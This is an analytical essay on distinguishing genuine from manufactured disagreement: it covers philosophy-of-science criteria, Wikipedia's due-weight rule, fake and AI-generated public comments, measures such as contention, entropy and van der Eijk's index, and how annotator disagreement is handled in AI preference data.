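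**Explicit argument.** Specialists must still be arguing about the claim. In 1992 the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied Congress against funding LIGO, an expensive new gravitational-wave detector, arguing that his own much cheaper devices were sensitive enough. Weber was an expert with published calculations and observations. An outsider who read the journals would have seen papers on both sides, but the refutation published in 1992 was really meant for the politicians. Other physicists had rejected Weber's claims in the 1980s, mostly in conversation at conferences, and had since ignored them.

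This probably holds up best of the four. People once argued at length for legal slavery, opponents answered them, and hardly any serious writer now defends it. But an absence of defenders is weaker evidence in ethics than in physics, where a detector can eventually find something or fail to. A moral argument may disappear because opponents refuted it, its supporters became afraid to make it, or it went out of fashion.

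Weinel meant the criteria for technical questions, such as whether AZT is safe enough to use, and left questions of value and preference to politics. If Mbeki had refused AZT because South Africa should not depend on foreign drug companies, or should spend the money elsewhere, Weinel would have had no basis for calling the dispute counterfeit. Removing a counterfeit dispute about facts can make the real dispute about values easier to see. By Weinel's rough calculation, a national programme could have prevented about 105,000 infections in babies over three years. Someone could still have defended the refusal on grounds of national independence, but would have had to take those infections into account.

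### Statins, and disputes that mix facts with values

Carlo Martini and Mattia Andreoletti extended this approach in *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies* (2021). They proposed six criteria that rely mostly on the social structure of science and apply directly to scientific reports. They applied the method to statins, drugs that lower cholesterol and help prevent heart disease.

Statins are a harder case than kiwi fruit because respected people have been on opposite sides. According to The Conversation's *BMJ vs The Lancet*, the quarrel began in 2013, when the BMJ, a leading medical journal, published two articles claiming that rates of side effects were much higher than clinical trials had reported. Rory Collins, an Oxford professor who had led statin trials, called the articles flawed and misleading. The editors of the BMJ and The Lancet were still arguing nearly three years later.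 In *Is statin-modified reduction in lipids the most important preventive therapy for cardiovascular disease?*, Hobbs, Banach and colleagues (2016) mention wilder complaints, including fears of suicide and cancer and allegations that the drugs do not work in women.

The phrase "statin controversy" covers several questions. How much statins reduce heart attack risk and how often they cause muscle pain are factual questions. Whether a healthy 60-year-old should take a pill every day for a small reduction in risk depends partly on how much that person minds taking pills. Criteria based on journals and scientific institutions can help answer questions about the drug's effects, but they can't determine what a small reduction in risk is worth. Anyone who labels the entire controversy genuine or bogus will probably be wrong about part of it.

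Philosophers have also tried to identify harmful dissent by its consequences. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner listed four conditions that together are enough to make dissent harmful to science. The conditions are that wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences, that the dissenting research breaks established standards, that it protects producers at the public's expense, and that producer risks and public risks fall mostly on different people. Tobacco research fits these conditions well, but denying that HIV causes AIDS does not, because it goes against the interests of the companies that make HIV drugs.

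Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), therefore proposed three broader conditions, any one of which would make dissent inappropriate: it comes from a politically illegitimate process, it distributes the risks of error unfairly, or it relies on standards of evidence outside a workable range. In one of Miller's examples, a researcher found that almost all ladybirds died after eight days of eating a genetically modified corn. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

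Only part of this carries over to value questions. Moral arguments have no equivalent of stopping an experiment a day early, and a test of fairness would be circular. Opponents of assisted dying say it is unfair to expose vulnerable patients to pressure for the sake of others' relief, and supporters disagree, so nobody can use fairness to decide whether the question is open. A test of political legitimacy works better because an observer can check, without having a view on the right answer, whether real people took part in a consultation and whether those affected had a chance to speak.

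Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, accepts that such criteria work for flagrant cases but thinks that many difficult ones depend on value judgements. For example, experts still disagree about whether dissent over the harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, is as illegitimate as the tobacco industry's was. Elliott also describes "manufactured consensus", which means claiming that scientists agree when there are reasonable opposing views. A model that is very quick to classify dissent as manufactured could easily contribute to this by dismissing real dissenters as the victims or agents of a campaign.

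### Wikipedia's due-weight rule

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires an article to cover the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. It instructs editors to disregard how popular a view is among themselves or the general public. The policy therefore counts acceptance among people who write in reliable publications, while OpenAI's rule does not specify whose acceptance counts.

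Jimmy Wales, the encyclopedia's co-founder, suggested a simple way to apply the idea in 2003, and the policy still includes it:

1. If a majority holds a view, it should be easy to support with commonly accepted reference works.
2. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent adherents.
3. If only an extremely small minority holds it, it does not belong in Wikipedia, true or not, except perhaps in an article about the view itself.

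A separate guideline covers fringe theories, meaning ideas that depart significantly from the mainstream view in their field. An article about the flat-earth movement can describe its beliefs at length, as long as readers can tell how specialists regard them. The article about the earth does not have to mention those beliefs.

Looking for prominent adherents works surprisingly well on value questions. John Rawls supported a right to a doctor's help in dying, and the physician and bioethicist Leon Kass is a well-known opponent. Tim Wu, the law professor who coined the term "net neutrality", favours the rules, while the law professor Christopher Yoo has argued against them. It would be very hard to name a prominent living person who thinks slavery should be legal. Someone applying the test in 1835 would have found William Lloyd Garrison for immediate abolition and John C. Calhoun for slavery,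 and so would have considered the question open, even though a headcount of voters might not have led to that conclusion. Bulk mailings don't affect the result, because even a million fake comments don't add a prominent adherent.

A view's famous supporters may not be competent to judge it. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist, denied that HIV causes AIDS, and Thabo Mbeki was sympathetic to that position while president of South Africa. Wikipedia still treats it as fringe because nearly all reliable medical sources reject it. A value question may have no comparable body of sources to outweigh a famous supporter's opinion. A company can also make a supporter prominent by paying for lecture tours and fellowships.

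Editors often disagree about what the rule requires. They argue on an article's discussion page, then on noticeboards where others can join in, and sometimes in edit wars. In 2021 they fought over whether the coronavirus lab-leak theory was a fringe theory or a legitimate minority view. Journalists had faced the same choice, and Elliott reports the criticism that many of them were too quick to present a scientific consensus.

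The rule can also protect a mistake that most books repeat. In 2012 the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse described trying to correct Wikipedia's account of the trial that followed the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago. The article stated that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing. Messer-Kruse knew from the trial records that this was false, but editors reversed the correction, properly applying the rule, because most published histories supported the older version. An encyclopedia that anyone can edit needs some defence against people who claim to know better than the experts, but this rule will sometimes exclude an expert who does know better. On moral questions, it also gives little weight to people who seldom publish, such as prisoners or the very poor, unless someone else writes about them.

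### The net neutrality comments

American regulators generally have to invite public comments before they change a rule, but they may go against the majority of those comments. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, it received 21.7 million electronic comments between 27 April and 30 August 2017, according to the Pew Research Center (2017). Its previous consultation, in 2014, had drawn nearly four million. Pew analysed the comments partly because it is hard to survey the public about anything so technical.

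The New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments to the FCC were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press). Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or roughly 50 cents per comment. It hired marketing companies, which copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One company used information stolen in a data breach. According to internal documents, the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

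Fake comments were at least as common on the other side. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and the investigators could not trace another group of more than 1.6 million. In total, about 9.3 million fake comments supported keeping the rules and 8.5 million supported repeal. Someone who took them all at face value would have seen a public split about 52 to 48.

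The comments that people wrote themselves showed a very different balance of opinion. The data scientist Jeff Kao sorted all 22 million comments and set aside form letters and fraudulent campaigns, which left about 800,000 distinctive comments, according to Stanford CIS's *#NetNeutrality*. Deleting duplicates would not have been enough, because one campaign for repeal had used mail-merge software to make 1.3 million comments look like individual messages, as Kao explained in HackerNoon's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked*. *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018) then examined the content of the distinctive comments. In a manual review of 1,000 of them, all but three opposed the repeal, Education Week (2018) reported.

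The 99.7 per cent opposition to the repeal cannot be generalised to all Americans, because people who spend an evening writing to a regulator usually feel strongly, and campaigners for net neutrality had worked hard to get them to write. Singel also warned, as quoted in Vice's *99.7 Percent of Unique FCC Comments Favored Net Neutrality*, that not all comments sent through online campaigns were fake. Kao's filter removed the views of real people who had signed form letters along with the forgeries. The 800,000 comments are good evidence that many people opposed the repeal and cared about it, but poor evidence of how many supported it, since supporters may simply have had less reason to write.

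The three people in Singel's sample who supported repeal could have had reasons as good as anyone's, so the comments don't show that the arguments were one-sided.

### AI-written comments

The New York investigators succeeded partly because the fraud was crude, and Kao's filter worked because the fakes resembled one another. Schneier on Security (2021) warned that AI was making it possible to mass-produce comments that seemed genuine. A language model can give each of a million comments its own story and spelling mistakes, so distinctive wording no longer shows that a person wrote the comment. Automated answers pose a similar threat to opinion surveys.

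In June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted seven to five against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The district regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, and its spokesperson called the number of comments unusually high. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology, used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign.

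When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the message and knew nothing about it. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) reported that it was not known who funded the campaign or how many people's names it had used without consent. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) describes how state legislators joined the calls for an inquiry in March 2026. Three denials are enough to justify an inquiry, but they don't show whether a few of the comments were unauthorised or nearly all of them.

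A comment is forged if it is submitted under someone's name without their consent, whether or not AI wrote it. Someone who dislikes the rules but writes badly may ask a chatbot for help, approve the draft and send it, and that person's opposition is real. Even accurate software for detecting AI-written text therefore couldn't separate forged comments from real ones. An agency needs to ask the people named whether they agreed to the message, as the South Coast staff did, preferably with a random sample large enough to estimate the share of forgeries.

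The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. According to Planning Magazine, they swayed the decision, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. But board members also heard other arguments, and some may have opposed the rules only because replacing a gas boiler can be expensive.

### Paid campaigns for reasonable views

Money behind a position does not prove that a controversy is manufactured, and it is not a reason to dismiss the position. The net neutrality comments are a counterexample, because both sides had millions of fakes. If fakery discredited a position, it would have discredited both keeping the rules and repealing them, which were the only options.

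Money is a poor guide to which dissent is harmful, even in factual disputes. In *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, Le Bihan and Amadi argue that an outside agenda is neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to harm science. The harm comes from producing skewed research and spreading it effectively, which an agenda may encourage. *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment* points out that conflicts of interest also tend to appear on every side. Opponents of vaccination accuse doctors of serving drug companies, and can cite real scandals in which companies wrote papers that prominent researchers signed.

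On value questions, a person's view often matters because they have an interest in the outcome. Broadband companies would gain from the repeal of net neutrality, and streaming services from keeping the rules. A dying patient has an interest in the law on assisted dying. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society, with money from the wealthy merchants Arthur and Lewis Tappan, sent large numbers of abolitionist pamphlets to people in the South, most of whom had not asked for them. Software that looked for rich backers and unsolicited bulk mail would have flagged the campaign. But the Tappans had not invented anyone's support, and the source of the money had no bearing on the pamphlets' argument.

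A better approach is to discount manufactured evidence without discounting the position it supports. Fake comments about net neutrality should count for nothing, whichever side they favour. Much of that dispute remains without them, including serious arguments for repeal. By contrast, very little remains of the case that smoking is harmless once the tobacco industry's own research and publicity are set aside.

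Judging what remains partly means deciding how to treat people. In *Dissent*, Kappel, whose account of reasonable dissent resembles Rawls's, observes that people who call a dissenting view unreasonable are seldom only describing it. More often they are commenting on how others should treat it. A company that trains a model to dismiss a position as manufactured is also recommending how others should treat that position, so it should be able to point to the forged names or the paid research.

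A manufactured controversy is harder to identify once the campaign behind it has persuaded people. Many smokers came to believe that scientists were divided about whether smoking causes cancer, and many people who doubt climate science today have never been paid by an oil company. Their disagreement is sincere, so even a poll with a perfect sample would count it. To find out that it began in a campaign, someone would have to ask them for their reasons and trace where those reasons came from.

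## How to put a number on disagreement

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die, and 600 say yes and 400 say no. These people are more divided than a group that splits 950 to 50. To measure how much more, or to compare the result with answers to a question that has five options, a researcher needs a formula. Researchers commonly use several, and which of two questions counts as more contested sometimes depends on the formula.

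### Yes-or-no questions

Let p be the share of people who say yes, so that 1 − p say no. Four simple measures are:

- The size of the minority, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p.
- The variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, it equals p(1 − p).
- Contention, the probability that two people drawn at random hold conflicting positions. Either the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse, so it equals 2p(1 − p).
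- Entropy, which measures how evenly people are spread over the answers. It equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

An even split has a contention of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. A 95/5 split has a contention of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. The 60/40 split on assisted dying has a contention of 0.48 and an entropy of 0.97 bits, so by either measure it is nearly as contested as an even split.

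When a question has only two answers, all four measures rise as the minority grows, so they rank questions in the same order. They differ in how much weight they give a small minority. A 5 per cent minority is a tenth of the largest possible minority, but a 95/5 split has 19 per cent of the maximum contention and 29 per cent of the maximum entropy. If a company treated every question above a quarter of the maximum as contested, the 95/5 question would count as contested under entropy but settled under contention. Entropy also gives more weight to stray answers. If 2 per cent of respondents say that slavery should be legal, contention reaches 8 per cent of its maximum and entropy 14 per cent.

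### Questions with more than two answers

Many surveys use a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" (1) through "neither" (3) to "strongly agree" (5). On this scale, the minority becomes everyone who didn't choose the most popular answer, and entropy becomes the sum of −p log₂ p over all the answers. If any two different answers count as a conflict, contention is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares.

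Three imaginary results show where the measures differ. The last column is an index by the political scientist Cees van der Eijk, which runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete polarisation.

| Answers | Minority | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Contention | Van der Eijk's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the middle | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% on each point | 80% | 2 | 2.32 | 0.8 | 0 |
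| Half at each end | 50% | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The even spread is the most contested result by entropy and contention, but the split between the two ends is the most contested by variance and van der Eijk's index. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the split would have the same entropy if the two halves had chosen "agree" and "strongly agree". That is appropriate when the options have no order, such as when people choose which of five charities should receive a bequest. It is misleading on an agree-disagree scale, because a fifth of the people in the even spread have no preference and another two fifths have only a mild one.

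Variance does take account of order, but it assumes that the step from "neither" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and nobody knows whether it is. According to the documentation for agrmt, a software package that calculates van der Eijk's index, researchers commonly consider the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) inappropriate for measuring agreement on such scales.

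Van der Eijk's index, published in 2001, uses only the order of the answers. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the smallest share that any chosen answer has, and remove that amount from every answer that anyone chose. The part removed is a flat layer.
2. Repeat this with what is left until nothing remains.
3. Score each layer. A layer that covers S neighbouring answers out of K scores 1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1), so a single answer scores 1 and the whole scale scores 0. Gaps between the answers lower the score, down to −1 for a layer with only the two ends.
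4. Average the scores, weighting each layer by the share of respondents in it.

Suppose 35 per cent of respondents choose each end of a five-point scale and 10 per cent choose each of the three points between. The first layer removes 10 per cent from each of the five points. It contains half the respondents and scores 0. The second layer is the remaining 25 per cent at each end. It contains the other half and scores −1, so the index is −0.5. If 95 per cent had chosen one end and 5 per cent the other, the index would be 0.8.

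A similar change can fix the contention measure. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (2017), their paper on the contention model, the computer scientists Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan concede that it makes little sense to treat all positions on a spectrum as equally opposed. They suggest giving each pair of positions a degree of conflict between 0 and 1 instead. If opposite ends count as 1 and each step as a quarter, the even spread has a contention of 0.4 and the split between the ends has 0.5, which reverses their order. However, this method again assumes that the steps are equal.

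### People who take no position

Polls usually include people who don't know or don't care. Counting "don't know" as another answer when calculating entropy can make a question look more contested if many people have no opinion. In the contention model, which measures the chance that two people drawn at random hold conflicting views, people without a view conflict with nobody but still count as part of the population. If 30 per cent say yes, 20 per cent say no and half have no view, contention is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. Among those with a view, it is 0.48.

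Dori-Hacohen and colleagues also adjust for the number of positions. With k positions, the highest possible contention is (k − 1)/k, so they multiply by k/(k − 1) to make the maximum 1. For two positions this doubles the score, so a 95/5 split scores 0.19. Their published figures use this normalised scale.

On that scale, the contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in the 2016 US election had a contention of 0.89 among voters. Including the estimated 41.1 per cent of eligible people who did not vote reduced it to 0.31, because the chance that two randomly chosen eligible people both voted is 0.589 × 0.589, or about 0.35, and 0.35 × 0.89 is 0.31. Whether 0.31 is the better figure depends on why people didn't vote. Somebody who couldn't get time off work may have had a strong preference, but the model would still count them as having none.

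The choice of positions to count can matter just as much. Utah was nearly the least contentious state when the researchers counted only Trump and Clinton. It became the most contentious when they added the other candidates, because Evan McMullin, an independent, had won 21.3 per cent of the vote there.

Contention can therefore be close to zero on a question few people have considered, such as the one about a dead parent's diary, even if those few are evenly split. Publishing the score together with the share of people who have no position would at least distinguish neglected questions from ones people agree on.

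### Whose disagreement?

Contention depends on the population as well as the question. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculated it from two 2014 Pew Research Center surveys, one of 2,002 American adults and one of about 3,700 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Ninety-eight per cent of the scientists said that humans and other living things have evolved, while 31 per cent of the public said that living things have always existed in their present form. If everyone else in each survey took the opposite side, normalised contention would be about 0.08 among the scientists and 0.86 among the public. The gap was similar for climate change, but scientists were about as divided as the public on offshore drilling and fracking.

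For evolution, we have good reason to prefer the scientists' figure because they know more about the evidence. The use of animals in research also had low contention among scientists and high contention among the public, but it is largely a value question. Scientists know better than most people what the experiments achieve, but they also carry them out, and they don't learn from their training how much an animal's suffering should count. Using their score to call the question settled would let a group with a stake in the answer decide it.

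Contention also varies by place. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, 51.9 per cent of British voters chose to leave, which gives a normalised contention of 1.00 after rounding. Among voting districts, contention was lowest in Gibraltar, at 0.16, where 95.9 per cent voted to remain. A model that described EU membership as an open question would have been right about the United Kingdom but rather misleading about opinion in Gibraltar.

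Measuring contention in the wrong population can give a very misleading result. Among the net neutrality comments, normalised contention is almost exactly 1 for the fake ones and about 0.01 for the sample of distinctive ones, and neither figure describes the American public.

### Disagreement within and between groups

A single national figure can also hide where the disagreement lies. Imagine two countries, each with two regions of equal size. In the first, both regions are split 50/50 on assisted dying. In the second, one region is 95 per cent in favour and the other is 95 per cent against. Both countries are evenly divided overall, with a contention of 0.5 before normalisation. But in the second country, two people from the same region have a 0.095 probability of disagreeing, while two from different regions have a 0.905 probability.

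Variance distinguishes these cases because the total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. In the first country, all of the disagreement lies within the regions. In the second, the total is 0.0475 + 0.2025 = 0.25, so 81 per cent of the disagreement lies between the regions.

This is also why an international conflict can look settled to people on each side. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues point out that each side may be fairly united, so the contention appears only when an observer considers the two populations together. A chatbot that judged contestedness by opinion in the user's country could tell people on each side that there was nothing to discuss.

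Regions and parties are not always the right groups. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI neutrality, groups people by their position on each issue rather than by party. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to divide respondents into two clusters so that people in the same cluster answer many questions as similarly as possible. The researchers then measure how far apart the clusters are, how much people within each cluster differ, and how equal the clusters are in size.

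Analysing several questions together can show whether the same people oppose each other from one question to the next, which two peaks in the answers to a single question can't show. Two stable camps that differ mildly on everything may be more polarised, in the ordinary sense, than a population with scattered but extreme opinions. Young and colleagues applied their method to American election surveys and found that polarisation rose between 1988 and 2024, mainly because the clusters moved apart from 2008 to 2020.

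They use entropy to measure how equal the clusters are in size, so a split of 95 and 5 per cent scores 0.29. They interpret this as a society that mostly agrees on one set of opinions, with a minority in dissent. The measure is sensible for describing a society, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the minority deserves a hearing.

### Weighting by importance

In February 2015, millions of people argued about whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold. An online poll about it had a normalised contention of 0.88, not far below that of the Brexit vote. Few people would call the two equally controversial. *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, by Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, therefore defines controversy as contention multiplied by importance, which is the share of a population that a topic affects.

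They tested the idea by ranking Wikipedia articles, counting everyone who had edited an article as affected by its topic. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, weighting by importance raised the performance of their contention score from 0.649 to 0.660, but lowered that of an older score by other researchers from 0.649 to 0.630. These results give little support for multiplying contention by importance, although the distinction between the two seems right.

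The larger difficulty is deciding who is affected. Suppose one adult in twenty is dying or close to someone who is, and only these people count as affected. A 60/40 split on assisted dying has a normalised contention of 0.96, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.048. A 95/5 question that affects half the population would score 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095, about twice as much. If everyone who might one day face a painful death counts as affected, the order reverses, so the ranking depends on a moral judgement about whose stake matters.

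Jang and colleagues avoid some of this by defining importance as the number of people who think a topic matters to them. But people can easily think a question is unimportant because it burdens only others, such as prisoners. It seems better to report importance separately, so that it can help decide how much care a question needs without hiding a real disagreement.

### What divided Germans in 2022

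In *What polarizes citizens?*, Teney, Pietrantuono and Wolfram (2024) applied van der Eijk's index to 817 political questions with five-point answers, which the polling company Civey had put to its online panel in Germany between January and October 2022. Only about 20 per cent of the questions scored below zero, where polarisation outweighs agreement, and none came near −1.

*Von wegen „Wokeness“* (Müller, 2024), a press release from the Free University of Berlin, reports that the most polarising question was whether every adult should automatically count as an organ donor unless they object. That question scored −0.55, the score that would result if, for example, 36.5 per cent of respondents chose each end of the scale and 9 per cent chose each point in between. A general speed limit on motorways scored −0.32, and letting pupils attend school without a Covid test scored 0.00.

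Questions about the environment, Europe and health were the most polarised. Questions about gender, and about education, research and infrastructure, produced the most agreement. This surprised the researchers, who had expected cultural issues to divide people more than others. The index measures only how much people agree, so a question on which nearly everyone opposes a minority's claim scores as high as one on which nearly everyone accepts it.

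Questions that mentioned a burden on individuals, such as a tax or a ban, also polarised people more, as did subjects that had been prominent in the news. Abstract questions polarised them less. In Müller's example, most Germans support equality between men and women in general but disagree about quotas. Teney and colleagues suspect that earlier surveys found little polarisation in Europe partly because they asked about broad principles. An AI developer who relied on such surveys could conclude that a subject was settled when people agreed only on the principle.

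These associations come from comparing different questions. The researchers did not test two wordings of the same question, so a difference between questions about costs and other questions may partly reflect their topics. The panelists were also volunteers, although Civey weighted their answers to resemble the population.

Perceived division is also different from actual disagreement. TU Dresden's *MIDEM Polarization Barometer 2025 shows the ideological and affective polarization in Germany* (2025) reported that over 81 per cent of Germans believed their country was divided. They saw immigration as the issue most likely to divide it, yet opinions were furthest apart on climate measures and support for Ukraine. Young and colleagues note that people consistently overestimate how far apart political groups are. Asking people whether a question is controversial therefore can't replace asking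 for their own views on it.

### Why answer shares cannot identify reasonable disagreement

A short proof shows that any measure based only on how many people give each answer has a limitation, however carefully someone chooses the formula and the population. Let p₁, p₂, … be the shares of people who hold each position. The measure is some function f(p₁, p₂, …).

1. Take a question on which 95 per cent hold one position and 5 per cent another, and suppose the minority has reasons that informed opponents take seriously.
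2. Take another question with the same shares, on which the minority has no such reasons.
3. The measure is f(0.95, 0.05) in both cases, because neither the content of the positions nor anyone's reasons for holding them enter the calculation.
4. So any rule that relies on this number alone must treat both minorities as reasonable or both as fringe, and it will be wrong about one of them.

Contention and entropy also stay the same if the majority and minority views swap while the shares stay fixed. Suppose that 5 per cent of voters in the 1830s wanted immediate abolition of slavery and 95 per cent did not, and that in a present-day poll 5 per cent say slavery should be legal and 95 per cent say it should not. Contention is 0.095 and entropy is 0.29 bits in both cases. A threshold high enough to exclude today's defenders of slavery would also have excluded the abolitionists.

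*Controversy Analysis and Detection* (Dori-Hacohen, 2017) gives a real example of such a swap. In the Pew surveys, 68 per cent of the scientists said it was safe to eat food grown with pesticides, while 69 per cent of the public said it was not. The two populations are almost equally contentious, but their majorities are on opposite sides. Contention also doesn't show whether support is rising or falling. A position with 20 per cent support has the same contention whether it has risen from 5 per cent or fallen from 60, although the rising position may be about to reopen a question and the falling one about to drop out of it.

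A more elaborate formula doesn't show why people disagree if its only inputs are the shares of people who chose each answer. The SimBench score has this limit, since it rates how closely a language model's simulated survey answers match the real shares. Agreement coefficients for annotators use more detail, because they track who gave which label to which text, but they also leave out people's reasons.

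The proof also applies to manufactured controversy. If a campaign turns a 95/5 split into 60/40 by persuading people or inventing them, the shares are the same as in a sincere 60/40 disagreement.

Shares can still be useful evidence, because large minorities may have serious reasons more often than tiny ones do. If so, a 40 per cent minority should raise the estimated chance that a disagreement is reasonable. But to make that estimate, someone must have examined the reasons in a range of earlier cases, and the estimate would be the same for any two questions with equal shares.

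More data can distinguish between two questions that each have a 5 per cent minority. A researcher might find that one minority grows to 30 per cent among people who know the relevant facts, while the other disappears. These figures are also shares, but they are useful only because the researcher has tested what people know and decided which facts are relevant.

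## Disagreement among annotators

AI companies collect a lot of evidence about disagreement because they often ask several annotators to label the same text or rate the same answer. A developer could treat a split among annotators as a sign that a value question is contested. But most of this evidence is lost when the company merges the judgements into a single label, and any disagreement still on record may reflect careless work as easily as a difference in values.

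### From ratings to a single label

To build a filter for abusive comments, a company might pay people on a platform such as Prolific to mark comments as toxic or harmless. For a chatbot, annotators more often read a user's message with two answers and pick the better one, or score a single answer on a scale. The company trains a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgments. It then tunes the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

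Suppose five annotators compare an answer that endorses assisted dying with one that stays neutral. If three prefer the endorsement, majority voting records the same result as if all five did. Averaging scores also hides disagreement, since an average of 50 out of 100 can mean that everyone is indifferent or that half love the answer and half hate it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, point out that voting can remove a minority's view entirely, while averaging only weakens it. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the way a developer combines ratings determines which interpretations remain visible to the system that learns from them.

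Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) observe in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets either used one annotator per example or published one merged label. Neither kind of dataset shows where annotators disagreed. They also cite evidence that training on merged labels rewards a model equally for a decisive choice whether the annotators agreed or were split. Such training is a fairly direct way to make a model settle contested questions too early.

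Perspectivism is the view that different judgements on subjective matters are worth keeping, so datasets should record each annotator's answer and models should learn from all of them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) contrast this with methods dating back to 1979, which assume that each text has one true label and estimate how often each annotator gets it wrong. Under that assumption, an annotator who regularly disagrees with the others looks unreliable. Perspectivist methods instead predict what each annotator would answer, or how answers would be distributed across a whole population.

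Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, object to the extreme position that no annotator's response is more correct than any other, because the data always contain some mistakes. A developer who preserved all disagreement would also preserve the mistakes of people who were tired or had misread the question.

### Agreement coefficients

Researchers usually report how well annotators agree with a coefficient that corrects for chance. For two annotators, the standard choice is Cohen's kappa:

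κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and can count a four-point gap on a scale as more disagreement than a one-point gap. Kraus and Kroll recommend it when different annotators have seen different items, which is common in large projects.

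A low kappa doesn't always mean that people disagree much. If two annotators each mark 5 of 100 answers as unacceptable and agree on 92, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.16. If each had marked 50 as unacceptable, with the same agreement, kappa would be 0.84. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) traces the description of this paradox to Feinstein and Cicchetti. The paradox matters here because a set of mostly settled value questions, such as whether slavery should be legal, will produce lopsided labels.

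These coefficients also measure agreement across a whole set of questions, so the same low value can come from a few questions that split the annotators evenly or from occasional slips on all of them. Only the first pattern would help a model recognise contested questions. A developer needs to see the answers to each question separately and to know why they differ.

### Carelessness, unclear wording and differing values

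Annotators may disagree because some weren't paying attention, because the text or instructions were unclear, or because they have different values. Xu, Santosh and Plank report an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement. Error alone accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. But the rest were not all differences in values, since people can also prefer answers of different lengths or tones.

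The simplest way to estimate carelessness is to ask the same person twice. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Inconsistency at that rate can make a unanimous group look divided. Suppose everyone holds the same view on a yes-or-no question, but each answer is wrong with probability e. One person will then give different answers on two occasions with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 25 per cent when e is about 0.15. A single round of answers would split roughly 85 to 15 even though everyone agrees. Two different people would also disagree 25 per cent of the time, so disagreement between people is evidence of different views only when it is more frequent than one person's inconsistency.

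*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a method. It estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves, uses the estimate to separate their stable opinions from noise, and then compares a model's prediction with each person's stable opinion instead of with the majority label. When the researchers applied it to a program that detects toxic comments, the program's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a measure where 1 means that it always ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one and 0.5 is chance. The score fell because the original evaluation had ignored people who consistently disagreed with the majority.

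Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found large inconsistencies in two existing datasets. One annotator saw the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a friendly reply, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harmfulness score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

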